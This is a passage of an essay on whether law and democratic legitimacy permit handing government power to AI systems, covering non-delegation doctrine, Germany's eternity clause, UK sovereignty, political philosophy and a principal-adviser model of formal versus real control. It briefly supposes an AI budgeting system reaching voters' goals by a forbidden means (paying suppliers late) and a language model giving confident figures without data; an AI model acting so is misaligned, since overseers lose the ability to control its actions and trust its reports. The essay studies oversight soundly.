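Eight years before this ruling, Coglianese and Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that Congress could authorise agencies to make rules by machine learning without violating the non-delegation doctrine. They imagined the federal workplace safety agency using it to choose a regulation. Officials would write several possible versions of a rule. A program would simulate how profit-maximising employers would respond to each version, then select the one that scored best on an objective function, a formula that defines the agency's goals in measurable terms. Coglianese and Lehr expected that many rules would not suit this method, partly because past data were collected before anyone had tried the new rule.

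They argue that machine learning requires an objective function, and that if courts accept a goal as loose as "the public interest", they should also accept one precise enough for a computer. Unlike the coal producers of 1936, they add, a machine has no business of its own to favour and is built to meet the goal that officials give it. Officials can also reject the rule it selects, change its instructions or turn it off.

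Coglianese and Lehr also compare the algorithm to a measuring instrument. A food safety official who uses a thermometer to decide how cold to keep fish has not delegated anything to it. Similarly, in *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), a federal court let the FCC rely on audience figures from a private firm, Arbitron, when it applied limits on how many radio stations one company could own. On the same reasoning, Coglianese and Lehr see no general obstacle when a statute simply gives a power to "the Secretary" and she decides to use an algorithm, just as she already relies on staff whom she can overrule.

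The comparison to a thermometer is the weakest part of this argument. Two honest officials who measure the same fish will get the same temperature, but they may disagree about how many injuries would justify closing a factory, and the objective function has to contain an answer. If Congress writes that answer into the statute, it has satisfied the doctrine. If the agency's programmers write it, the formula may be precise, but a judge still couldn't tell from it what Congress wanted. Kagan's reply about numerical caps also applies here, since Congress can set a number and still leave the important choice to someone else.

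The technology has also changed since the 2017 argument, which assumed that humans would write every possible rule and that an algorithm could not draft one from scratch. Newer systems can do the research, analysis and writing that make up much of the work of governing, as Caputo (2025) observes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*. An official can now ask a language-model agent in a single sentence to write a rule that protects workers at reasonable cost. That sentence might be as intelligible as many statutes, but it lacks the precision of the formula that was supposed to make machines easier to control than human agencies. A private company will usually have trained the model, which brings back the worry about self-interest behind *Carter Coal*.

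Coglianese and Lehr concede that officials may be unable to check a fast-moving system while it works, but argue that they could still change or disable it afterwards. That answer is reasonable for a rule that has not yet come into force, but much less helpful to a hospital that has already closed a ward.

An AI system's opacity could also make its rules hard for courts to review. *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund*, an analysis by the American law firm Gibson Dunn, highlights the Court's requirement that a statute's standards let "both the courts and the public" work out whether an agency has followed the law. An agency could publish its objective function and still be unable to explain why the system selected one rule over another, so judges might be unable to tell whether the rule served the published goal. The courts might accept test results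 instead of an explanation, but no judge has yet had to decide whether that is enough for a rule that a machine selected.

American law on agencies has also become stricter since 2017. The article relied in part on *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended this in 2024. The Court has also developed the "major questions" doctrine, which requires Congress to speak very clearly if it wants an agency to decide a matter of great importance. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, suggests that these two changes explain why the Court felt able to keep the lenient intelligible-principle test. They make it risky for an agency to let an AI system write important rules under an old statute that doesn't mention AI. They would do much less to stop Congress from openly giving a system that role.

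In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue that deciding who receives welfare or housing is an act of governing, and they object that governments routinely let algorithms do it without legislative authorisation or public consent. They do not think a Secretary's power to overrule the system is enough, because the people's representatives never agreed to its use. In the later *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai also make the case for automation more conditional, advising administrators to ask first whether an AI tool is likely to do better than the existing process.

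Even a statute that satisfied the non-delegation doctrine could fail for other reasons. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law must be an officer appointed as the Constitution requires, and nobody has explained how software could be one. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately in the FCC case that delegating power to agencies independent of the president raises serious constitutional questions. A system that made decisions without being subject to the president's direction would raise the same questions. Congress can therefore very probably let a system draft rules for officials to adopt, but it probably cannot let one issue important rules in its own name.

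### Amending the constitution

An essay from the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, bases the non-delegation doctrine on the ordinary law of agency. Under that law, someone who is given a power because of her particular qualities may not pass it to a third person. On this view, the same rule binds Congress as the people's agent. But the argument applies only to Congress, because if the people are the principal, they could presumably choose a different agent by changing the constitution.

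Voters in the United States could lawfully do so through a constitutional amendment, though not by a national vote. Two thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states have to ratify it. The only restriction still in force on an amendment's content is that it cannot take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. An amendment that gave the president's powers to a named AI system would be valid if 38 states ratified it.

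In Germany, a vote to hand authority to an AI system would be void. The Basic Law allows two thirds of both chambers of parliament to amend most of its provisions, but Article 79(3), known as the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic state in which all public authority comes from the people, who exercise it through elections and other votes and through legislative, executive and judicial bodies. The Federal Constitutional Court connects the eternity clause to Germany's experience of "creeping erosion or sudden breakdown" in a democratic order.

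The Federal Constitutional Court explained what this protects in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009*, usually called the Lisbon judgment. Members of parliament and others had challenged the law approving the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union more powers. The judges upheld the treaty. But they found that an accompanying law gave the two chambers too little say over later changes to those powers, and barred Germany from completing ratification until parliament had corrected that law.

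According to the judgment, parliament may transfer powers to the Union only within defined limits, and Germany must in principle be able to take them back. Parliament may not issue blanket authorisations or let the Union decide how far its own powers extend. The judges also said that parliament must keep enough room to make real choices on certain matters, including criminal law, the use of force by police and soldiers, the main decisions on taxing and spending, basic social policy, and culturally important subjects such as schools and family law. The Bundestag must itself approve each armed deployment of soldiers abroad, but the requirement is looser for the budget, where outside obligations may affect spending as long as the Bundestag keeps overall responsibility.

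In its press release on the judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court called the protected core of the constitution "an inalienable element" of a people's democratic self-determination. The judges allow a great deal of delegation but forbid alienation, which is close to Dahl's distinction.

The Lisbon judgment concerned a union of states, so applying it to software takes some guesswork. The Basic Law expressly commits Germany to European integration but not to automation, which would make delegating power to a system harder to justify than delegating it to the Union. But parliament could end a domestic scheme without negotiating with 26 other governments, which might make the delegation easier to justify. A law that let a system divide a fixed hospital budget among the regions, and that parliament could repeal, might well be upheld. A law that let a system set taxes and spending as a whole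 would almost certainly be struck down, and a constitutional amendment would not make it valid.

Ordinary German law is already stricter than this for many individual cases. Since 2017 the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion. European rules add further limits.

Germans might still have one lawful way to go further. Under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. The Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany could give up its sovereignty to a European federal state only through a direct decision of the people, because such a step would be irrevocable. It left open whether the eternity clause would also restrict a people writing a new constitution. It is therefore unclear whether Germans could lawfully vote to be governed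 by a machine.

The United Kingdom has no comparable barrier. Parliament can make or repeal any law by a simple majority, and no court can strike down an Act for violating a constitution. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 already lets a computer make decisions that the law assigns to the Secretary of State, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament could lawfully do the same for school funding or planning permission. A few senior judges suggested in *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005) that they might resist an extreme statute, such as one that abolished judicial review, but no court has tested this.

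British law makes it hard to give authority away permanently. Each Parliament can repeal its predecessors' Acts, so a statute that gave an AI system power "for ever" would last only until a majority voted to repeal it. Britain's membership of the European Union is a precedent. In 1972 Parliament passed a statute giving European law effect in Britain, where it came to override conflicting Acts, and Parliament later repealed that statute. Leaving took more than three and a half years from the referendum, and civil servants had to rebuild functions, such as trade negotiation, that they had not performed for decades. Even if repeal were legally simple, taking power back from an AI system that had run the hospitals for a generation could be just as slow.

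### Approval that nobody tests

All these rules work best against an open transfer of authority, which requires a nomination form naming the software, a bill or a proposed amendment that a judge can compare with the constitution. A hospital minister who signs the system's draft every January without reading it creates no such text, because the statute still gives her the power and she has used it.

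Consumers' Research argued that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the private company's projections. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that it was enough that the projections could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given", and that it did not matter how often the FCC changed them. Kagan gave a good reason for not counting rejections. The company might discuss its figures informally with FCC staff before submitting them, so that disagreements never became public, or its task might be so narrow that there was little to dispute.

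Both explanations were plausible for the FCC, which had its own staff and detailed rules. Neither would hold for the ministry that had lost its statisticians, because the minister would have nobody to discuss the figures with, and people can disagree about much of how a hospital budget is divided. Her signature would still pass the same test. Coglianese and Lehr even say that humans keep ultimate control as long as an official has to sign or approve the rule.

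American officials must personally consider the evidence before they decide, but courts rarely investigate whether they did. The Supreme Court stated this duty in a 1936 case about charges at the Kansas City stockyards, when it held that "the one who decides must hear". When the dispute came back in 1941, the Court said that lawyers should never have been allowed to question the Secretary of Agriculture about how much of the record he had read and how far he had relied on his staff.

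In the Lisbon judgment, the German judges wrote that democracy means more than preserving formal principles of organisation, and that parliament and government must keep a formative influence on political developments. A future court might use that passage against a ministry that had stopped deciding anything. But the Lisbon case concerned a treaty and a law approving it, which people could challenge before either took effect. If a minister fell into the habit of agreeing with an AI system's recommendations, there would be no particular date on which anyone could bring a case.

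The minister lost the English gravel case because he had put his policy in writing. A minister with more cautious lawyers would write that she had carefully considered the system's recommendation and agreed with it, and she could reuse that statement every year.

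## Would a popular vote make rule by an algorithm legitimate?

The British Parliament could lawfully hand the hospital budget to an AI system by a simple majority, and Americans could hand over much more by amending their constitution. The lawfulness of these changes doesn't settle whether people ought to obey the system. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) distinguishes authority from legitimacy, though many writers use "legitimacy" for both. A government has authority if its commands create a moral duty to obey them. It has legitimacy if it may rightly issue and enforce those commands because of how it reached them. Suppose the system decides that a hospital must close a ward. If the system has authority, the hospital's managers should close the ward even if they think the decision is mistaken, and if it has legitimacy, the state may compel them when they refuse.

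### Legitimacy and popularity

Social scientists, following Max Weber, often call a government legitimate if the people who live under it believe that it is. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) call this descriptive legitimacy and contrast it with normative legitimacy, which depends on whether those in power meet the moral conditions for holding it. They point out that a person who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is not reporting what other people believe. The public can also be wrong, as it was about Volkswagen and Enron, which had good reputations until their misconduct came to light.

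Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated decisions, because people rarely question an institution they deal with every day, computers seem objective, and private owners often keep their systems' workings secret. The surveys in which half of Europeans would give parliamentary seats to an AI are therefore weak evidence about whether it would be right to do so. People can also fail to accept a system that performs well. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could provoke a political crisis if the public did not recognise its right to decide.

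A binding referendum can transfer power to an AI government, whereas telling a pollster that one would accept such a government changes nothing. The difference is like that between signing a contract and saying one would sign it. But a vote might still not make the transfer legitimate, just as some contracts are void even when everyone has signed them.

### The case from results

A supporter of rule by an AI system could argue for it in four steps:

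1. Good results are what justify a government.
2. An AI system could produce better results than elected politicians.
3. The voters consent to its rule.
4. Its rule would therefore be legitimate.

Many philosophers accept something like the claim about results. They value democracy because democratic states tend to respect human rights, settle conflicts peacefully and become prosperous. In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman tests this view with an imaginary "algocrat". It has analysed everything that anyone has ever digitised and has data about what citizens want, but it may overrule their wishes because it decides by its own judgement of justice and the common good. People who care only about results can object that present systems are biased and easy to hack. But if engineers overcame these problems, Lechterman argues, those people would have to regard handing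 government over to algorithms as a moral obligation.

That is more than most supporters of a referendum would want to prove. If results alone justify a government, the voters' consent adds no legitimacy, and a country that voted no would still have a duty to install the algocrat. Anyone who thinks the referendum matters must believe that a legitimate government needs more than good results.

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), the Norwegian political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues more cautiously that a society should first work out its fundamental moral values and then adopt the policies that serve them best. In his view, AI should have the power to find and carry out such policies in areas where it becomes better than people at doing so. He asks readers to imagine a society that discovers a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give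 the box a goal and it returns a policy. In rigorous tests it does much better than human experts, but nobody can work out how it reasons.

Sætra concludes that a society could reasonably use such a system if people chose its goals, monitored its results and kept a backup in case it failed. He calls his defence of the idea shallow because it leaves aside bias, privacy and several other problems. He also does not think that existing AI could do the job. According to the University of Oslo's summary of his talk there, he argued that people who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger defences of it.

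The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained how good results could create a duty to obey. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he described authority as a service to the people under it. Someone has authority over people if they would act more successfully on the reasons they already have by following that person's instructions than by relying on their own judgement. The instructions should reflect those reasons and replace people's own weighing of them, instead of becoming one more thing to weigh. A regional hospital director, for example, may want the national budget to save as many lives as possible. If the system divides the money better than she can, Raz's theory suggests that she should accept its division, whether or not she consented to it.

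But authority of this kind varies with the person and the subject. Raz's example was an expert pharmacologist, who may not be under the government's authority on the safety of drugs because she would gain nothing by deferring to it. The official who knows that the coastal region cannot recruit nurses is in the same position on that part of the hospital budget. Raz also thought that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Most people would include the choice of a spouse among these matters, and a nation might well include the choice of its government.

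### Better by whose standard?

People can agree on all the facts about a policy and still disagree about whether its results are good. Suppose the hospital system has 200 million euros left to spend. It could pay for stroke units on the coast, which would save 900 people a year, most of them over 80, who would live another six years on average. Or it could pay for the care of newborn babies in the capital, which would save 300 a year, who would live another 80 years. The stroke units are the better choice if the aim is to save as many lives as possible, but newborn care is better if the aim is to save years of life, since it would save 24,000 of them rather than 5,400. More data about strokes or babies would not show which aim is right.

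Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Andrew Sorota wrote a *New York Times* essay about Albania's AI minister, *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*. They argue that algorithms can make government more efficient but cannot decide between competing values. Taken literally, that is wrong, because a language model will choose between the babies and the stroke patients if asked, and give reasons. But a citizen who disagrees has no more reason to defer to the model than to a philosopher who chose the same way.

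Some opponents of democracy share this reluctance. In *AI, Democracy, and the Importance of Asking the Right Questions* (2021), the computer scientist Ognjen Arandjelovic wants to use AI to help replace democracy with something better. He says the aim should be rule for the people, not by them, and observes that nobody proposes a popular vote on which medicines to approve. But he also says science cannot settle how much safety to give up for cheaper building materials, and he firmly rejects letting AI systems without feelings make laws.

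Sætra's solution is for citizens to choose the values and the system to choose the policies, which works only if people can separate the two. A system could instead try to learn what citizens want by observing them, as in "data democracy", a proposal by the British writer Jamie Susskind that Lechterman discusses. A central system would combine data on people's purchases, journeys, searches and even metabolic rates into a more detailed picture of their wishes than any election provides. Lechterman replies that much of what it recorded would be bingeing and impulse buying that people regret. Some of their real wishes are to hurt or dominate others, and somebody would have to decide whether to count those. People also change their minds when they argue with one another, so a system that only measured their existing wishes would leave out part of what democratic debate is for.

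Even if everyone agreed on the goal, the system would have to stay within the powers that voters gave it. They might let it divide the hospital budget, for instance, but forbid it to borrow money or change the total. Suppose it could save more lives by paying the hospitals' suppliers six months late. That would in effect be borrowing from them, so the system would be pursuing the voters' goal by a means they had forbidden.

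People voting in a referendum would be approving the system's limits along with the system, but even a very capable system might not reliably keep to them. Voters could not test this themselves, so they would depend on the developer to run the right tests and to act on bad results even when a delay was expensive.

A long record of success would not remove this uncertainty. Sætra notes that Covid-19 caused problems for many machine-learning models because their developers had trained them on normal behaviour. A system that divided hospital budgets well for ten ordinary years might fail in a crisis, when its decisions mattered most.

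A government should also be judged by how it affects the people who live under it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill rejected the common saying that a good despot would be the best ruler, arguing that even a despot of superhuman ability would be managing the affairs of a mentally passive people. Sætra hopes that rule by algorithm would make people less passive, since politics would be easier to follow if it dealt only with basic values. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design the algorithm that a food charity used to allocate deliveries. The service became more efficient, and participants thought its decisions fairer. This is encouraging evidence for letting people help write an algorithm's rules, but the project involved one small service whose workings participants could grasp.

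### Does knowing better give a right to rule?

Suppose a system did know which policies were best. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) sets out the traditional argument for giving power to those who know best: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and people with such knowledge should rule. Estlund finds inconclusive the replies many democrats give, that politics is a matter of preference or that everyone knows about as much as everyone else. He objects to the step from knowledge to power, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows much more about surgery than her patient does, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

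Estlund thinks that a government needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept. He discounts objections from people who are crazy or vicious, but not from people who are merely mistaken. He argues that even if the pope knew God's will, it would not follow that the state may force atheists to obey laws based on Catholic doctrine. By the same reasoning, an AI system's knowledge would not entitle it to rule people who reasonably doubted that it had such knowledge.

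Estlund applied this to economists in a 2006 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound. He argued that they should not get more votes, even if they do know best, because reasonable citizens can doubt it. In his reply, *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us." He also suspected that a defence of democracy based on general acceptability was close to circular.

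Caplan is right that numbers alone do not justify much, but Estlund's argument also relies on how accurate democratic decisions are. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake. The verdict binds him partly because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, are better than chance at identifying who is guilty. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people for a similar reason. There may be more accurate ways to make laws, but he holds that democracy is the most accurate of those that all reasonable people could accept.

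This gives a machine an opening that Estlund's pope lacks. Anyone can compare a forecast of winter hospital admissions with the number of patients who came, whereas an atheist cannot check what God wants. After ten years of accurate forecasts, people would find it hard to reasonably doubt the system on that subject. If its rule became acceptable to every reasonable point of view and was also more accurate than voting, Estlund's theory would seem to favour it. But admission figures could never show that the system was right to put newborn babies before stroke patients, so reasonable people could still doubt its judgement about values, however well it forecast.

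The philosopher Daniel Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, also rejects the idea that knowledge gives experts a right to rule. Obeying an expert helps people only if it makes up for something they cannot do themselves. If they find it as hard to identify a good expert as to judge the policy, they gain nothing by obeying one. In a divided society, different people also have reason to trust different experts. Likewise, if conservative voters trusted one company's AI model and socialists another's, neither model would have authority over the whole country.

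The legal scholar John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, extends Estlund's argument to algorithms. He believes that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. If only results mattered, a court could justify treating witnesses cruelly to get more accurate verdicts. But treating everyone with respect does not make a process legitimate if it clearly leads to terrible decisions. Danaher then argues that people must be able to take part in public decisions and understand how they are made, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

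He illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where a program assigns each item to any free shelf space. The arrangement is efficient, and workers know its purpose, but they cannot find anything unless the program directs them. Danaher fears that citizens could end up in a similar position. If the state is going to use force against them because an algorithm picks them out as likely tax evaders, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors the algorithm uses, not just know its purpose.

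Danaher does not conclude that governments should get rid of such systems. They could help an understaffed tax office find fraud, and careful designers might make them less biased than human officials. People would therefore have to weigh these gains against the loss of participation and understanding. A referendum is one way to do this, although voters would be deciding how much understanding to give up while they still had it.

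Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that Danaher blames too much on opacity. He argues that secrecy or obscurity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate the public's rights or its own obligations. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations, so standards designed for human rulers apply to them with less force. That may be true of the program, but the people who use it still have obligations. A minister who owes a hospital an explanation for closing its ward still owes one if she bought a program that cannot supply it.

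### Ruling as equals

Many philosophers value democracy for reasons other than its results. Lechterman describes an influential view that democracy is part of treating people as social equals. A monarchy or an aristocracy gives some people more power than others, and so implies that they are wiser or worthier. Even if a queen ruled superbly and her country had excellent hospitals, her subjects would still be her social inferiors.

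An AI system might not create this kind of inequality, because it would not live among its subjects or expect privileges from them. Lechterman therefore doubts that the argument from equality can rule out his algocrat. Sætra suggests that people under an AI technocracy would be more equal than in any democracy, since they would be equally free to debate society's values and "equally deprived" of a part in making policy.

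In an example from Estlund that helps to test this reply, a country replaces every vote, including elections, with a coin toss. The procedure is perfectly fair, because everyone has the same chance of changing the outcome, namely none, but hardly anyone would accept it as a substitute for democracy. Estlund attributes this to people also wanting decisions that are better than random. A good AI system could provide those, so the example counts against it only if people object to their powerlessness as well as to the randomness. Many surely would, since people who are equally powerless, like prisoners sharing a cell, do not govern together.

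The claim that everyone would be equally powerless is also factually doubtful. Sætra admits that putting AI in power means, in a sense, putting its makers in power, and that most of them want to make a profit. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a program that American judges have used to assess defendants before trial. It gave its maker, Northpointe, some of the state's influence over who stayed in jail. If a company could retrain the system that governed a country, its engineers would have power that everyone else lacked. Sætra says that no group would have reason to object to rule by his magical box if nobody had made it, but real systems have makers. Public ownership would only change who those makers worked for.

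Some philosophers also defend democracy by appealing to people's interest in living in a world they helped to make. Lechterman writes that people ruled by the algocrat would not fully recognise themselves in their society, however well it served them. He is unsure how much this matters, and thinks many people might give up that recognition for much less injustice.

The philosopher Joe Slater develops a similar idea in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (2025), through a story about a referendum. Politicians start to copy the proposals of an AI system called Landru because its policies are better than theirs. After many years, one politician ignores its advice, with bad results, and the outraged public votes to let Landru make all policy. Slater stipulates that Landru passes the laws people would want if they were fully informed. He thinks something is still missing, because the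 people do not authorise those laws.

He compares Landru to an office assistant. If she orders new furniture without permission, she wrongs her employer, even if he was about to order the same furniture. If he has authorized her to decide such things, she does not wrong him, but he still has not made the decision himself. The referendum puts Landru in the position of the authorized assistant. Slater wants more than authorization, and suggests that a community could keep its autonomy by voting on the decisions an AI system proposes, as long as it understands them well enough. Few existing democracies would meet this standard, since voters almost never approve individual laws, though they can dismiss the people who pass them.

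### What voters can consent to

The doctor in Estlund's example may operate because her patient agreed to the operation. A vote for rule by an AI system would also bind people who had not agreed. If 55 per cent of voters choose the system, the other 45 per cent have not consented to it. John Locke argued that people consent to a government merely by enjoying its benefits. Estlund replies that nobody can consent without realising it, since the point of asking for consent is to let people decide. Stone and Mittelstadt also think automated systems often fail to meet the standard for consent, because people cannot understand or avoid them. They are more optimistic about democratic authorisation, in which citizens decide through a shared procedure who may hold power.

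People who lose a democratic vote usually have two good reasons to accept the result. They had the same say as everyone else, and they may win next time. The second reason no longer applies if the vote permanently transfers power to an AI system.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people can hand over power but not its will. It may agree with what its ruler wants today, but it cannot promise to want whatever he will want tomorrow. If it simply promises to obey, it stops being a people and becomes a master's subjects. An electorate that agreed in advance to every future decision of an AI system would be making this promise. But Rousseau also thought that citizens had to approve their laws in person, and that the English were free only while they were electing their parliament, so his whole theory is an objection to parliaments as well as to rule by AI.

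In the *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), Locke wrote that the people give a legislature the power to make laws, not to make new legislators. A parliament therefore may not pass its power on to anyone else, presumably including a machine. A referendum could still be allowed, since Locke thought that the people themselves could choose their form of government. But he also thought that nobody can give away more power than he has, and that no one has a right to arbitrary power over his own life or anyone else's, so the people cannot give such power to a ruler. On Locke's principles, they might appoint an AI system that had to respect their rights, but not one that could do whatever it judged best.

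Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) explains why a free choice can be void. Mill thought society should normally let adults make their own bargains, out of respect for their liberty. But someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty, so liberty cannot be the reason for enforcing the sale. Similarly, the usual reason for respecting a referendum is that a people has the right to govern itself, and this is a poor reason for enforcing a decision never to do so again. The comparison with slavery is imperfect, because people under an AI government might still choose their work, homes and friends. But the referendum is worse in one respect, because the man in Mill's example sells only himself, while a majority would also give away the political liberty of everyone who voted no.

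Voters who put an algorithm permanently in charge would give away their children's right to govern themselves as well as their own. Both Locke and Rousseau denied that parents could do this. If a country held such a vote in 2030, nobody under 48 in 2060 would have been old enough to vote in it.

A permanent transfer of government to an AI system would take away later generations' power to make political choices, even if voters approved it. A defender of the vote could answer that all constitutions govern people who never approved them, and that Germany's eternity clause even forbids later generations to change certain principles. But that clause takes one choice away from later Germans to protect their power to make others, such as replacing the government, rewriting the tax code or leaving the European Union.

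### Lending power

Most of these objections disappear if voters only lend the system power. Rousseau allowed the people to appoint a government as their servant and to dismiss it. He proposed regular assemblies that would open with separate votes on whether to keep the form of government and whether to keep the people running it. Locke held that the people could remove a legislature that betrayed their trust. Mill objected to a bargain that a person could never get out of, but people can quit an ordinary job. The voters of 2060 could also end the arrangement.

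A popular vote could therefore legitimately give an AI system a limited power for a limited time, provided that people had chosen its goals and could take the power back. This delegation would be similar in principle to what legislatures already do with central banks. The system could still make bad decisions, but Estlund's account of juries suggests that people can have a duty to accept some bad decisions from a good procedure. No vote could make a permanent transfer of power legitimate, because the vote's authority comes from a right that the transfer would destroy.

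A legal right to take power back is useful only if voters can judge the system and govern without it. Suppose the law requires a referendum on the hospital system every five years. To vote sensibly, people would need to know whether another division of the budget would have saved more lives. If the only health statistics came from the system itself, they would have to judge it on its own evidence. They would also need some way to run the hospitals after voting no, which is why Sætra insists on a backup. A ministry that has lost its statisticians cannot provide that backup, and training new statisticians takes years.

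People might also stop asking whether the algorithm's rule is legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt's point about familiar institutions would apply strongly to a system that had paid for every hospital since most voters were children. In Slater's story, elected politicians can still reject Landru's advice, but citizens are furious when one does. Flanagan observed that delegation and alienation look the same until citizens change their minds, and Landru's citizens no longer expect to change theirs.

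The disruption of returning to human officials could keep voters from doing so even if they wanted to. Suppose officials would now divide the budget slightly better than the system does, so that hospitals would treat 1 per cent more patients each year, but switching would first cause a year of confusion in which hospitals treated 5 per cent fewer. It would take about five years to make up the loss, and many voters would reasonably decide to keep the system. As more of the old officials retired, the year of confusion would get worse, and the majority against switching would probably grow. Someone who saw only the referendum results might conclude that the public was increasingly happy with the system.

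## When is human control real, and when is it only formal?

Formal control is the legal right to make, approve or veto a decision. If the hospital budget legally requires a minister's signature, the minister has formal control over it. Substantive control is the practical ability to understand a decision, change it and make the change stick. Voters who lend power to an AI system on condition that people supervise it need officials with substantive control, but a statute can easily provide only formal control.

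The distinction is much older than AI. Max Weber noted that bureaucrats may have a great deal of control over the machinery of the state even though they do not own it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) turned his observation into a mathematical model of a superior and a subordinate. They remark that top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects, and that a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

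### An official and her adviser

In the model, an official has the final say over which of several projects to carry out, if any, and an adviser recommends one. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one would turn out very badly, so neither person would pick at random. Both investigate, and each learns either everything about the projects or nothing. The official learns everything with probability E, and the adviser does so with probability e.

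If the official is informed, she chooses the project she prefers, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser is informed, he recommends the project he prefers and she accepts it. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The official therefore determines a share E of the decisions, and the adviser determines (1 − E)e.

Suppose a health minister and her staff understand 60 per cent of the decisions that reach her, and her advisers understand half. A few years later, most of her staff are gone, and her adviser is an AI system that understands nearly every decision.

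| | Official determines | Adviser determines | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.6, e = 0.5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| E = 0.05, e = 0.95 | 5% | about 90% | about 5% |

The law is the same in both rows. The minister can still overrule any proposal, but after the change she knows enough to do so in only one case out of twenty. A government might still want the change because people understood only 80 per cent of the decisions before it, whereas people or algorithms understand 95 per cent afterwards.

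### When following the adviser is rational

An official who signs what she does not understand is not necessarily lazy. In the model she would be foolish to do anything else, as long as her interests overlap with the adviser's. Aghion and Tirole call this overlap congruence and write it as α. In the simplest version, α is the probability that the adviser's favourite project is also hers. When it is, she gains a benefit B, and when it is not, she gains nothing but loses nothing either. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

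EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If B is 100, the minister in the first row of the table expects 60 + 20α and the minister in the second row about 5 + 90α. If the adviser shares her preferences nine times out of ten (α = 0.9), she gets 78 in the first case and 86 in the second, so she is better off having lost control. If the adviser shares them half the time, she gets 70 and 50. The two arrangements are equally good for her when α is about 0.78. These calculations include only the results she wants, not the value of people governing themselves.

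A better adviser also gives the official less reason to check. If she learns about a decision herself, her expected benefit rises from αeB to B, a gain of (1 − αe)B. If α is 0.9 and B is 100, she gains 55 when the adviser is informed half the time, but only 14.5 when it is informed 95 per cent of the time. Her incentive to investigate falls by almost three quarters, even though nobody has told her to stop and the adviser has done nothing dishonest. Even a conscientious minister might sensibly spend her time on more urgent work, such as settling a strike.

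A shortage of time has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with many subordinates learns less about each one's work, and that she investigates less when a decision is urgent. If she trusts a subordinate enough, she approves the proposal without checking it. They give the example of external examiners who take no interest in a thesis until it arrives, and by then usually have to accept it.

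They see some inattention from above as useful, because a human adviser whose boss keeps overruling him has little reason to investigate anything. In their model, it is always best for a firm's boss to be somewhat overloaded, because that convinces her subordinates that she will not interfere too much. This is a good reason for ministers to leave good civil servants alone, but it hardly applies to software. A minister can reject an AI system's figures every day for a year without making it less thorough, so she can check it more closely than she would check a person.

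Even an official who knows very little can use her veto to obtain information. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the possible projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the adviser proves that his proposal is not that one. A minister could refuse to sign any division of the budget until she has seen proof that no region will have to close its only maternity ward. This works only with what economists call hard information, which the recipient can verify. If the system merely assures her that no such ward will close, she is no better off.

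### What the model leaves out

The adviser in the model admits ignorance, because a blind guess might turn out very badly for him too. A language model without good data about the coastal region may still produce a confident figure. In the cases where the table shows that nothing happens, a minister who accepts every proposal would be acting on guesses.

The official also knows how closely the adviser's interests match hers. A real minister would have to estimate this, and the best way is to investigate some decisions herself and compare her answers with the system's. If she stops investigating because the system seems trustworthy, she also stops collecting evidence about whether it is.

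In the model, a minister has either all the information or none, but real ministers usually have some. A minister who has read a clear two-page summary may feel that she understands the division, and wrongly count herself as informed, when she knows nothing of the assumptions behind it.

In the basic model, the superior loses nothing by overruling the adviser. Aghion and Tirole also consider a variant in which the adviser can start a project without approval and the superior can stop it later at a cost. She then intervenes only if the mistake would cost more than correcting it. If changing the hospital budget in March would cause 60 million euros of disruption, a minister who finds a 40 million euro error should leave it alone. The model also treats each decision separately, so it cannot describe a ministry that gradually loses the ability to investigate.

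Outsiders would find it hard to tell how often an official is informed. They could count how often she overrules her adviser, but Aghion and Tirole warn that advisers hold back proposals they expect to fail. For a similar reason, the US Supreme Court did not count how often the FCC changed its private company's figures. An informed official may also let small matters pass and save her interventions for important ones. To outsiders, her long series of approvals would look like that of an official who signs because she knows no better.

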